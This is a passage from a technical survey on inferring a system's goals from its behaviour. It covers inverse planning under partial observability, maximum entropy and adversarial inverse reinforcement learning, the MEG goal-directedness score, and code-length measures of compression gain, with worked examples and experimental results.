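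A planner that has computed values for every belief can start from any prior without planning again, but one that covers only reachable beliefs may have to rerun for a new prior. The system may also be wrong about how its actions work or how reliable its observations are. Each such model of the environment changes the Bellman equation, so N_u candidate rewards and N_m possible models require N_u × N_m plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), whose grid worlds are fully observable, cites a 2025 proof that gaps between a system's world model and its actual environment strictly limit what an observer can learn about its goals from behaviour.

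Bayesian inverse planning infers goals and beliefs together. At each step, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of the action given the goal and belief, the next state, and the new belief given that state. It then sums the products over every possible history of states. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) compares named hypotheses by the difference in their log-likelihoods, which it updates after every action. Apart from the prior weights, this is the difference in code length between two agent descriptions. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of mental variables, such as beliefs and goals. These methods compare mental explanations only with one another, so an observer who wants the compression gain still has to add a device description.

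### Inferring rewards when the beliefs are known

Choi and Kim assume that the observer knows the system's initial belief, the transition and observation probabilities, and everything the system observed. The observer can then reconstruct each belief with the update rule, and only the reward is unknown. Their algorithms guess a reward, solve the POMDP for it in an inner loop, compare the resulting policy with the recorded behaviour, adjust the guess and repeat.

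The experiments tested three versions on five small problems, with 2,000 recorded trajectories for each. The version in the table below looks for a reward whose best policy produces the same discounted average features as the record. In these runs, the features mark which action the system takes in which state. The last three columns give the values of the original policy and the policy for the inferred reward, both measured by the true reward, and the computing time.

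| Problem | Hidden states | Reward parameters | Original value | Recovered value | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 6 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 7 |
| One-dimensional maze | 4 | 8 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 5 |
| Five-by-five grid | 25 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 80 | 8.64 | 8.64 | 728 |
| Rock Sample | 129 | 1,024 | 21.11 | 17.83 | 13,486 |

In Heaven/Hell, the system must first visit a priest to learn which of two places is heaven. In Rock Sample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. The rover's environment has 129 states, fewer than many of the grids in which exact planning takes a fraction of a second, yet inferring one reward took almost four hours. In all the experiments with recorded trajectories, the POMDP solver took an average of 78.83 per cent of the computing time. Another version of the algorithm did much worse on Rock Sample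 with the same 1,024 parameters, with a value of −26.42.

Choi and Kim found a much faster method for cases where the observer has the policy itself, written as a finite-state controller, a graph in which each node specifies an action and each observation determines the next node. The inferred reward must make this controller at least as good as its alternatives. In Heaven/Hell, where the controller has 18 nodes, checking every one-step change would require 4.63 × 10¹⁵ comparisons. A theorem from the POMDP literature let them change the destination of one observation at a time, which reduced the comparisons to 3,260, and the computation took 6.2 seconds.

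These algorithms return one reward, so its code length gives only an upper limit on the length of the agent description.

Later work relaxes some of Choi and Kim's assumptions or avoids the planning. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) gives the observer a formal specification of the task, which partly makes up for the difference between what the observer and the system can see. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers problems in which a system gathers evidence until it decides to stop. Its algorithms for these problems need neither the observation probabilities nor a POMDP solver, but they don't extend to POMDPs in general.

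*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) drops the assumption that the observer has a correct model of the environment. It reconstructs beliefs from a learned model and fits a reward to people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Errors in the model distort the reconstructed beliefs, and the paper derives an upper bound on the resulting error in the reward. The bound applies to rewards learned from stated preferences, so it does not directly limit the error in a compression gain, which is computed from behaviour alone.

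The reward can also depend on hidden state. The reward for "fetch the coffee, then deliver it" depends on whether the system has already fetched the coffee, even if the observer has no record of this. A reward machine keeps track of such stages. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer the machine from how the best policy varies with the history of events. They prove that histories up to a certain finite length are enough to identify the machine, except that machines consistent with the same policy cannot be distinguished.

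### Reading beliefs from internal states

An observer who can look inside a system has more evidence than its actions alone. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine with internal states, inputs and outputs. An interpretation map assigns each internal state a belief about the hidden states of some POMDP. The interpretation is consistent if the belief changes according to Bayes' rule whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, and if the machine's output is always the best action for its current belief.

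Biehl and Virgo give the example of a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of the first of two hidden states. The machine outputs action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If m is 0, the machine outputs action 1, and then input 1 moves m to 0.25 while input 2 moves it to 0.67. Bayes' rule gives the same two numbers for the POMDP they attach to the machine, and the machine's output rule is the known optimal policy for that POMDP.

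The machine's beliefs must be consistent, but it can satisfy the definition even if its model of the world is false and its actions fail in the real environment. The definition therefore separates a mistaken belief from a strange goal more directly than behaviour can. But it requires full knowledge of the machine's internal workings. It also requires exact Bayesian updating, which excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' rule.

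Consistency alone also can't separate agents from devices. For any deterministic machine with a finite set of inputs, an observer can invent a POMDP whose hidden states are copies of the machine's internal states and change in the same way. If the reward is 1 for whatever the machine outputs in each state and 0 for anything else, the machine meets both conditions. This is the action-matching reward with beliefs added. Code length handles it as before, because the invented POMDP must list all the machine's transitions and outputs and so is no shorter than a device description.

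*Formalising the intentional stance 2* drops the internal states and interprets only a system's outward behaviour, so it is closer to the compression gain.

Existing scores for goal-directedness are defined for environments with hidden states but have been calculated only for fully observed ones. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that knows neither its own position nor the cheese's but can smell which direction the cheese is in. Their maximum entropy goal-directedness is defined for the mouse, but their published algorithms cover only fully observed problems. Orseau and colleagues define their agents over whole histories and allow them to learn about an uncertain environment, but their balloon experiments are fully observed.

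## Fitting one reward by gradient with deep inverse reinforcement learning

An observer who planned separately for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ yes-or-no rewards on a 10 by 10 grid would need about 10²⁰ years. The observer can instead search for one reward that predicts the behaviour well and leave the rest out of the sum. If the observer counts the bits needed to specify that reward, the resulting code is never shorter than the code from the mixture over all rewards, so the search can only overstate the length of the agent description and understate the compression gain.

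Deep inverse reinforcement learning represents the reward as a neural network with parameters θ. The observer starts with arbitrary parameters, calculates how a small change in each one would affect the probability of the recorded actions, adjusts them all slightly to raise this probability, and repeats. Each step requires computing one plan, so a thousand steps on the 10 by 10 grid take about six seconds at a billion operations per second.

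### Maximum entropy models of behaviour

The search needs a model in which a small change in the reward causes a small change in the predicted probabilities. An ε-greedy policy doesn't qualify, because its probabilities stay constant until the best move changes and then jump. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derived a smoother model from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random distribution that matches the known facts. Here the facts are averages of chosen features of the record, such as the miles of motorway per trip. If a path's reward is a weighted sum of its features, then under this model the path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

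Suppose three routes between two places have the same reward, and two of them share their first road. The maximum entropy model gives each route probability 1/3. A soft-optimal policy whose action values assume that every later choice is optimal gives the two possible first roads equal probability. The separate route then gets 1/2, and the other two get 1/4 each. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 300,000 road segments as states and 22 features. Describing a trip took an average of 6.85 nats with the maximum entropy model and 7.91 with the other.

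The formula for paths is exact only if every action has only one possible result. When results are uncertain, the 2008 method multiplies the formula by their probabilities, which overestimates how often a system will gamble. Suppose a safe road is worth 9, while a shortcut is worth 10 half the time and −100 the other half. The method gives the safe road a weight of e⁹ and the shortcut about 0.5e¹⁰, so it predicts the shortcut 58 per cent of the time, although the shortcut is worth −45 on average. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a high enough return can make any possible path likely under this formula, however much luck it requires.

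Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected the error by maximising causal entropy, which measures how random each action is given only what the system has seen by the time it acts. The resulting policy comes from soft value iteration, which solves the Bellman equation for a system that keeps making mistakes, with β fixed at 1:

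$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

The value of a state now depends on how many good options it offers as well as how good they are. In the example with three routes, the shared road leads to two equally good continuations, so its value is higher by ln 2 and the policy takes it twice as often as the separate road. Each route again has probability 1/3. The formula needs no rationality parameter β because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

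Ziebart and colleagues also proved that if an observer knows only the average features of the behaviour and how the environment works, encoding the actions with the maximum causal entropy policy gives the shortest worst-case expected code length of any policy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the maximum entropy principle to very large populations in which each member responds to the distribution of all the others.

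### The gradient

Gleave and Toyer derive the gradient for any reward that is differentiable in its parameters. For a run with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the log-probability of each action is Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. When the observer adds these terms up over the whole run, the value of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel exactly if actions have certain results, and on average otherwise, which leaves

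$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{actions}) = \sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t) - V_\theta(s_0)$$

The derivative of the first term comes directly from the record. For the second, the derivative of V in any state is the average of the derivatives of Q, weighted by the policy's own probabilities. Applying this rule at each step until the end of the run gives the total derivative of the reward that the policy would collect on average. The gradient is therefore

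$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{observed}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{predicted}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

If the reward has one parameter per cell, the gradient for each cell is the number of observed visits minus the number expected under the current reward. For example, if an object spends three steps of a run in a cell and the expected number is one, the gradient for that cell is 2, and the next update raises the cell's reward.

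The predicted term takes the most computation. The observer calculates it by running soft value iteration backwards from the end of the run, then following the resulting policy forwards to count the expected visits. Each gradient step changes the reward, so the observer has to repeat both calculations at the next step. In the formula for total computation, the number of gradient steps replaces the number of candidate rewards, but the term for computing each plan remains. On the grid with 20 doors, where one plan takes about a minute, a thousand steps take at least 17 hours. With 40 doors, the observer can't complete even the first step, because the table of action values is too large.

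### Neural network rewards

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. The network calculates a reward for every state, and the planner solves for the policy and the expected visits. Backpropagation, the standard method for finding how each network parameter affects the output, then converts the difference between observed and expected visits into a change in θ.

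One test used a grid of red and blue cells. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its three-by-three neighbourhood were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can express this rule. The network reconstructed the reward accurately, even though 30 per cent of the actions in the recorded runs were random. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes, which assume that similar inputs have similar rewards, gave inaccurate rewards for neighbourhoods missing from the recorded runs. On another test, a 32-by-32 grid with smoother rewards, the network needed more recorded runs than the Gaussian process method to do equally well.

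When the reward is a network, the log-likelihood can also have many local maxima, and gradient ascent may stop at a poor one. This problem doesn't arise when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the log-likelihood is then concave in the weights and gradient ascent will reach the best ones.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the system has a goal and asks which one. MacDermott and colleagues adapted the method to measure how far a system pursues a goal at all. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a known reward. For every average total reward that some policy could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it. In a fully observed Markov decision process, each of these is a soft-optimal policy π_β for some β between minus and plus infinity. MEG is the margin by which the best of them predicts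 the system's actions better than random choice does:

$$\text{MEG}_r(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln\frac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here π is the system's actual policy and |A| is the number of available actions. An observer who only has recordings of runs can average over those runs instead.

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A soft-optimal policy moves towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is ln 2. The average log-probability of a move is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with ln ½, or −0.69, for random choice. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between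 two moves.

To find the best β, the observer compares the average reward the system collects with the average π_β would collect, and changes β in proportion to the difference. The mouse collects an average of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. At β = 0 the predicted average is 0, so a step of size 1 raises β to 0.6. The predicted average is then 0.54, so the next step raises β to 0.66, and further steps bring it closer to the best value, ln 2, or 0.693. The predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so the search can't get stuck at a lower peak. For a mouse that never misses, the best β is infinite, and the calculated score approaches 0.69 without reaching it.

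Because β can vary, the score does not depend on the scale of the reward. If the observer fixed β at 1, the perfect mouse's moves would take 0.13 nats each under rewards of 1 and −1, but only 0.018 under rewards of 2 and −2, although the goal is the same. Because β can also be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MEG therefore does not distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it, an ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an observer who wants to separate the two could make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random.

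One of their theorems can reduce how far ahead the observer must plan. If the system's actions affect a distant outcome only through some nearer variables, the system scores at least as high for the best reward on those variables as for the best reward on the outcome. A system with a goal for next week must then also appear to have one for tomorrow, so the observer can find evidence of a goal without planning a week ahead.

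When the reward is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any reward in a chosen class attains. The algorithm represents this class with a neural network whose parameters are θ. In each round, it runs soft value iteration for the current reward and β, updates β as before, and updates θ using the difference between the observed and predicted derivatives of the reward with respect to θ.

### Experiments on a windy grid

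MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner, and the goal is the top right corner. The top-row squares between them are a cliff, and with probability 0.3 wind pushes the system one extra square up. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-reward version, they fitted a network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

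In the first experiment, the systems were ε-greedy, with ε ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. As ε rose, MEG fell from 2.4 nats to nearly zero for the true reward and from 26.1 nats to 0.09 for the fitted reward. The 2.4 is surprisingly low, since an optimal policy scored 37.8 and a system with ε = 0.1 still makes the best move about nine times in ten. This is probably because an ε-greedy system makes disastrous mistakes as often as harmless ones. A few steps onto the cliff lower its average reward so much that the soft-optimal policy with the same average is far more random than the system.

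The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four:

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG for the fitted reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal covers more squares, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The scores for the true reward mostly follow this pattern, although the four-square goal scores slightly higher than the three-square one. The scores for the fitted reward stay high because an optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its moves better than the true reward does.

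### Why the result is a lower bound

MEG is a maximum over rewards, so any reward the search finds gives a score no higher than the true MEG. The first row of the table probably shows an underestimate, with fitted rewards averaging 34.3 over several random starts. The true reward depends only on the system's square, so a sufficiently flexible network could represent it, and a complete search would then score at least 37.8.

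In a large environment, the observer would have to estimate action values and average rewards from sampled runs (Monte Carlo estimation). MacDermott and colleagues note that the result is then only an approximate lower bound. A sampled average can be too high by chance. Inaccurate action values can also produce a policy that is not soft-optimal for any reward in the class, and that policy might predict the behaviour better than any policy that is.

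Each gradient step still involves a planning problem even with sampling, so MacDermott and colleagues' warning about high-dimensional settings still applies. The observer must also be able to run other policies in the system's environment, because a record of the system's behaviour does not show how much reward those policies would collect.

### Rewards and devices that cost nothing

A lower bound on MEG may exceed the compression gain, because MEG is the gain calculated with random choice as the only device and no bits counted for naming a reward. Both changes raise the score.

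For the object that circles a two-by-two block, a reward for being in those four cells adds 0.69 nats to MEG at every step, because it halves the number of likely moves. But the compression gain for the same reward becomes more and more negative, because learned reflexes predict the moves better than the reward does.

MEG does not penalize complex rewards. Its restriction on variables excludes the action-matching reward but still allows complicated rewards over states. Suppose an object follows an arbitrary winding path of 20 moves that never touches itself. A reward that is high at the end of the path and strongly negative on every cell outside it predicts each move, so MEG reaches its maximum of 20 ln 4, or 27.7 nats. Describing that reward means specifying the whole path, which takes about as many bits as listing the moves, so a penalty on description length would eliminate the gain.

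MEG leaves out the bits needed to describe the reward, but this matters less for long records, because MEG is an average per run and the observer has to describe the reward only once. At ten bits per square, a reward table for the 40 squares of CliffWorld would take 400 bits. The fitted reward for the one-square goal saves 34.3 nats, or 49 bits, per run, so it would save more than 400 bits within nine runs. For the system with ε = 0.9, where the saving is 0.13 bits per run, this would take about 3,000 runs.

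### Updating the policy and the reward together

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, reduce the planning in each step by improving the policy only once, rather than until it is optimal, before making a small change to the reward. The improvement calculates the action values of the current policy, including a bonus for randomness, and makes each action's new probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Repeating this with a fixed reward would converge quickly to the soft-optimal policy, and the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up.

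They prove that after K rounds, the average error in the policy's log-probabilities, which is the error in code length per move, is at most proportional to 1/√K. Cutting this error to a tenth therefore takes up to a hundred times as many rounds. The average squared gradient shrinks at the same rate, so the search approaches a point where no small change in the reward improves the fit. That point is the best reward in the class if the reward is a weighted sum of features, but it may be only a local peak if the reward is a neural network.

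The theorem covers a version that calculates exact action values in every round, which still requires going through every state. For large problems, Zeng and colleagues replace this calculation with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a method that trains networks for the policy and the action values on sampled runs. The algorithm therefore has to keep interacting with the environment while it learns, which they list as a limitation.

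They tested it on simulated robots with one recorded run per task. On a four-legged robot, it learned a policy that earned 4,984 under the true reward, compared with 5,926 for the expert and 4,572 for the best earlier method. They also fitted a reward to one four-legged robot and used it to train a partly disabled one, which earned 188, compared with 156 for the best earlier method and 320 for training on the true reward. The fitted reward therefore captured part of the goal in a form that worked for a different body. These figures measure performance, not how much the reward shortens a description of the behaviour.

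### Route preferences in Google Maps

The largest of these applications fits a reward to the routes people choose in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) represents the world's roads as 200 million states, over 600 times as many as in the Pittsburgh study. Barnes and colleagues trained a reward with up to 360 million parameters on 110 million trips. The final model took 1.4 years of graphics processor time, spread over many processors.

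Planning on this scale is possible because road networks are an easy case. The result of every turn is certain and each trip has one known destination, so Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast shortest-path method, can find the best route. Barnes and colleagues also split the world into regions that they could train on in parallel. Merging road segments that have only one way out and reorganising busy junctions made training 2.7 times faster.

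Their main change to the planner limits how far ahead it considers alternatives. Dijkstra's algorithm first finds the best route to the destination from every segment, and soft value iteration then runs for only H steps. This models a driver who weighs all routes for H steps and then follows the best one. An unlimited H gives the full maximum entropy model, and H = 1 gives the soft-optimal policy that assumes optimal choices from the next step on. In their tests, H = 10 was the most accurate setting and trained 70 per cent faster than the full model. They suggest that people may consider all routes only up to some distance and approximate beyond it. If so, a planner that uses less computation can describe a system with limited foresight better than an exact planner can.

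The final model predicted 49.6 per cent of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8 per cent for a baseline that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties, a relative improvement of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the improvement was 24.1 per cent, but there was no worldwide data for these and the model was tested only in selected cities. Most of the improvement came from fitting a flexible reward. The new planner was only 0.4 per cent more accurate than the next-best inverse reinforcement learning method for driving, and 0.2 per cent for two-wheelers.

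A reward that predicts more routes exactly can still give a longer description. In tests on nine cities, a reward with a separate parameter for every road segment predicted 49.3 per cent of driving routes exactly, while a weighted sum of features predicted 45.5 per cent. But the code length was 26.7 nats with the first reward and 3.9 with the second, because the first gave extremely low probabilities to some of the routes people took. Combining the separate parameters with a neural network gave a code length of 2.9 nats, compared with 3.6 for the network alone.

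That saving of 0.7 nats leaves out the bits needed to describe the parameters. At one bit each, 360 million parameters would add 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats, to the description of each of the 110 million training trips, which is more than the saving. The actual figure may be lower, because the training method pushes many of the parameters towards zero.

Some of the parameters don't represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, though the gate is never closed. The fitted reward gave the gated segment a large bonus, which cancels the penalty for private roads and so corrects the error in the observer's map.

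## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary gradient fitting, the observer computes a new plan after every change to the reward. Adversarial methods instead train a policy and a reward together, without computing a finished plan for each reward. The policy learns to earn the current reward, while the reward changes to favour the recorded behaviour over the policy's current behaviour. If training succeeds, the policy ends up behaving like the system and the reward stops changing.

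### Guided cost learning

If every action has one certain result, the maximum entropy model gives a run τ with total reward R(τ) the probability exp(R(τ))/Z. The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible runs, and its logarithm is the starting value V(s₀) that soft value iteration calculates. When the environment is too large for that calculation, the observer can estimate Z from M sampled runs, as Finn, Levine and Abbeel proposed in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016):

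$$\hat Z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(R(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here q(τ) is the probability that the sampling policy produces run τ, and dividing by it corrects for the policy producing some runs more often than others. The estimate is most accurate when q is proportional to exp(R), because every term then equals Z. The soft-optimal policy for the current reward samples runs this way, so improving the policy also improves the estimate. In each round, the policy produces a few runs, the observer adjusts the reward using all the runs collected so far, and the policy takes a small step towards higher reward.

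Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. The robot placed a dish in a rack in every trial and poured almonds into a cup in 84.7 per cent of trials. When they trained a new policy using only the fitted pouring reward, success dropped to 34 per cent. They found that on complex tasks the fitted reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward. The policy is enough for a robot that has to pour almonds, but an observer attributing a goal needs the reward.

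### Generative adversarial imitation learning

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains a policy to match the system's behavior without recovering a reward. It works with a policy's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Ho and Ermon prove that fitting an unrestricted reward and then planning for it gives a policy with the same occupancy measure as the system, so an algorithm can aim for that match directly.

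Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a state-action pair came from the recorded behaviour or from the policy. The policy receives a higher reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as recorded. With the best possible discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the recorded distribution of state-action pairs and the policy's own.

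On most of the simulated robots tested, the policy almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the original system's performance. Training took about as many steps in the environment as ordinary reinforcement learning needed to train the original systems on their true rewards. Fitting the reward therefore takes roughly as much interaction as solving one planning problem, rather than solving one at every gradient step.

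### What the AIRL discriminator learns

When GAIL's policy matches the system perfectly, its discriminator outputs ½ for every pair, so the observer can't read a reward from it. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, found a form of discriminator that does contain a reward, and proved that training it is equivalent to guided cost learning. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this form to single actions in a method called AIRL:

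$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The function f is a neural network, and π is the current policy. In each round, the policy produces some runs, the observer adjusts f so that D better separates these runs from the record, and the policy is trained to increase the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Summed over a run, this reward equals the total of f plus a bonus for randomness, so the policy moves towards the soft-optimal policy for f.

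At the optimum the policy equals the system's own policy π_E and D is ½ everywhere, which means that

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$$

This quantity is also the advantage, which is the soft action value minus the value of the state. For the mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, f is ln 0.8, or −0.22, for a move towards the cheese and ln 0.2, or −1.61, for a move away. These are the negative code lengths of the two moves. The unrestricted f is therefore an action-matching reward, which gives no compression gain once the observer counts the bits needed to describe it.

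An observer could get the same function without adversarial training by counting how often the system takes each action in each state. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to give adversarial training a better starting point. It extracts both a policy and a reward from one round of behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions by supervised learning.

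### When the reward transfers

To separate the goal from the policy, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The reward g depends only on the current state. The terms with h can change how the reward is spread over time, but not which policy is best. Fu and colleagues prove that at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, every action has one certain result, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if both can follow from the same state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

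An open grid can fail this last condition. If the nine-by-nine grid were coloured like a chessboard, every move would take the object to a cell of the other colour, so it could never reach both a black cell and a white cell in one move from the same cell. Over a fixed number of steps, a bonus for standing on black cells would not affect the object's choices, so its behaviour could not reveal the bonus. The condition holds if a move into the outer wall leaves the object where it is, because the object can then sometimes choose between the two colours.

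The experiments tested whether the fitted reward still worked after the environment changed. In one, a policy had to get around a wall that had moved to the other side of a maze. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Rewards that could depend on actions favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked. In another, Fu and colleagues fitted a reward to a four-legged robot's behaviour and then disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot.

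Leaving actions out of the reward can also exclude part of what a system pursues. On a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892, while the version whose reward could depend on actions scored 1,840.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, explains that GAIL's feedback does not transfer because it depends on how often the system visits each state, which depends on the environment as well as the goal. The review also gives a statistical reason why adversarial training succeeds. In large samples, a logistic discriminator acts like a comparison of average features that gives each feature the best possible weight, so nobody has to choose the features by hand.

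Recordings from a single environment may not be enough to identify a transferable reward. Earlier work showed that a reward can transfer if the observer has watched the system in environments that work in sufficiently different ways. Because such recordings are hard to collect, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents an algorithm for choosing which environments to record. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments and then chooses the ones that would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. The paper's guarantees on transfer hold for any transition probabilities, and the rate at which the error shrinks does not depend on how many environments are available.

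*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how well fitted rewards work in unfamiliar states. In a simulated recommendation service, the experimenters made each task's preferred genre increasingly rare among the items on offer. The return fell by about 17 percentage points for each additional 10 per cent of time spent outside the states in the original data with two existing methods, one of which was IQ-Learn, which fits action values first. It showed no such decline with a method that pools information across tasks. The loss of return in this test is equivalent to a KL divergence between policies, which is the average number of extra nats needed to encode one policy's actions using the other's probabilities, so a reward that transfers badly also compresses badly in new situations.

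Convergence guarantees have also improved. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study an adversarial method that penalises both large rewards and sudden changes of policy. They prove an error bound proportional to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice runs and N is the number of recorded runs. The error is a gap in performance, including the penalties, rather than a gap in code length.

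Several recent methods train language models this way. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains one model to write answers like an expert's and a critic to tell the model's answers from the expert's. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts AIRL to learn a reward for reasoning steps. The reward has to change with the policy because, as *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) explains, an improving policy can produce outputs unlike anything in a fixed reward model's training data. All these methods reward the text that the model produces, so their rewards are for actions, the kind of reward that MacDermott and colleagues exclude.

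### Getting a code length from the trained policy

An adversarial run produces a policy network, and summing −log π(a|s) over the record gives a valid code length for the actions. But a receiver who has only the reward can't decode them, because the network was trained by repeated comparison with the record and may have learned habits of the system that don't follow from the reward. The sender would have to transmit the network too, which makes the result a device description, in which the network does the compressing and the reward adds nothing.

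The observer can avoid this by freezing the reward, discarding the policy and training a new policy on the frozen reward without access to the record. If the sender and receiver agree on the training program and its random seed, the receiver can reproduce the new policy. The length of the reward plus the length of the actions encoded under that policy is then the length of a proper two-part code. This requires solving one full planning problem. If the new policy falls short of the best one, the code will usually be too long, which understates the compression gain. The almond-pouring robot shows that the shortfall can be large.

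Matching state-action distributions is also a different aim from encoding actions. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a perfect match would give the shortest code, but an imperfect match might give a much longer one. Suppose a system turns left once in every 1,000 moves and the policy never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Ho and Ermon define it, is only 0.0007 nats, but the code length is infinite because the policy gives left turns zero probability.

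Finn, Christiano and colleagues explain that when a policy can't represent all of the behaviour, adversarial training makes it reproduce some of the common patterns well and leave out others. Maximum-likelihood training, which is the same as minimising code length, instead makes the policy spread probability over all of them.

### The bias from estimating Z

The observer could instead calculate the code length directly from the reward, as log Z − R(τ), and use the sampled estimate of Z. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals Z. But the code length contains the logarithm of Z, and the logarithm curves downwards, so the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality):

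$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat Z\big] \le \log \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Z\big] = \log Z$$

On average, the observer therefore makes the agent description too short and overstates the compression gain.

Suppose there are 100 possible routes. One has a reward of ln 101, or 4.62, and the other 99 have a reward of 0, so Z is 101 + 99 = 200. If the system takes the good route, the correct code length is ln 200 − ln 101, or 0.68 nats. An observer who samples ten routes uniformly at random misses the good one 90 per cent of the time. The estimate of Z is then 100 and the code length is −0.01 nats, which would mean a probability above 1. If the good route turns up once, the estimate is 1,100 and the code length is 2.39 nats. The code length averages 0.22 nats over all cases, so the observer overstates the gain by an average of 0.46 nats per trip. If the observer uses the same estimate of Z for 100 recorded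 trips, the total error averages 46 nats.

Using more samples reduces the bias, raising the average code length to 0.56 nats with 100 samples and 0.67 with 1,000. When the number of samples M is large, the bias is about v/(2M), where v is the variance of a single term in the estimate, divided by Z².

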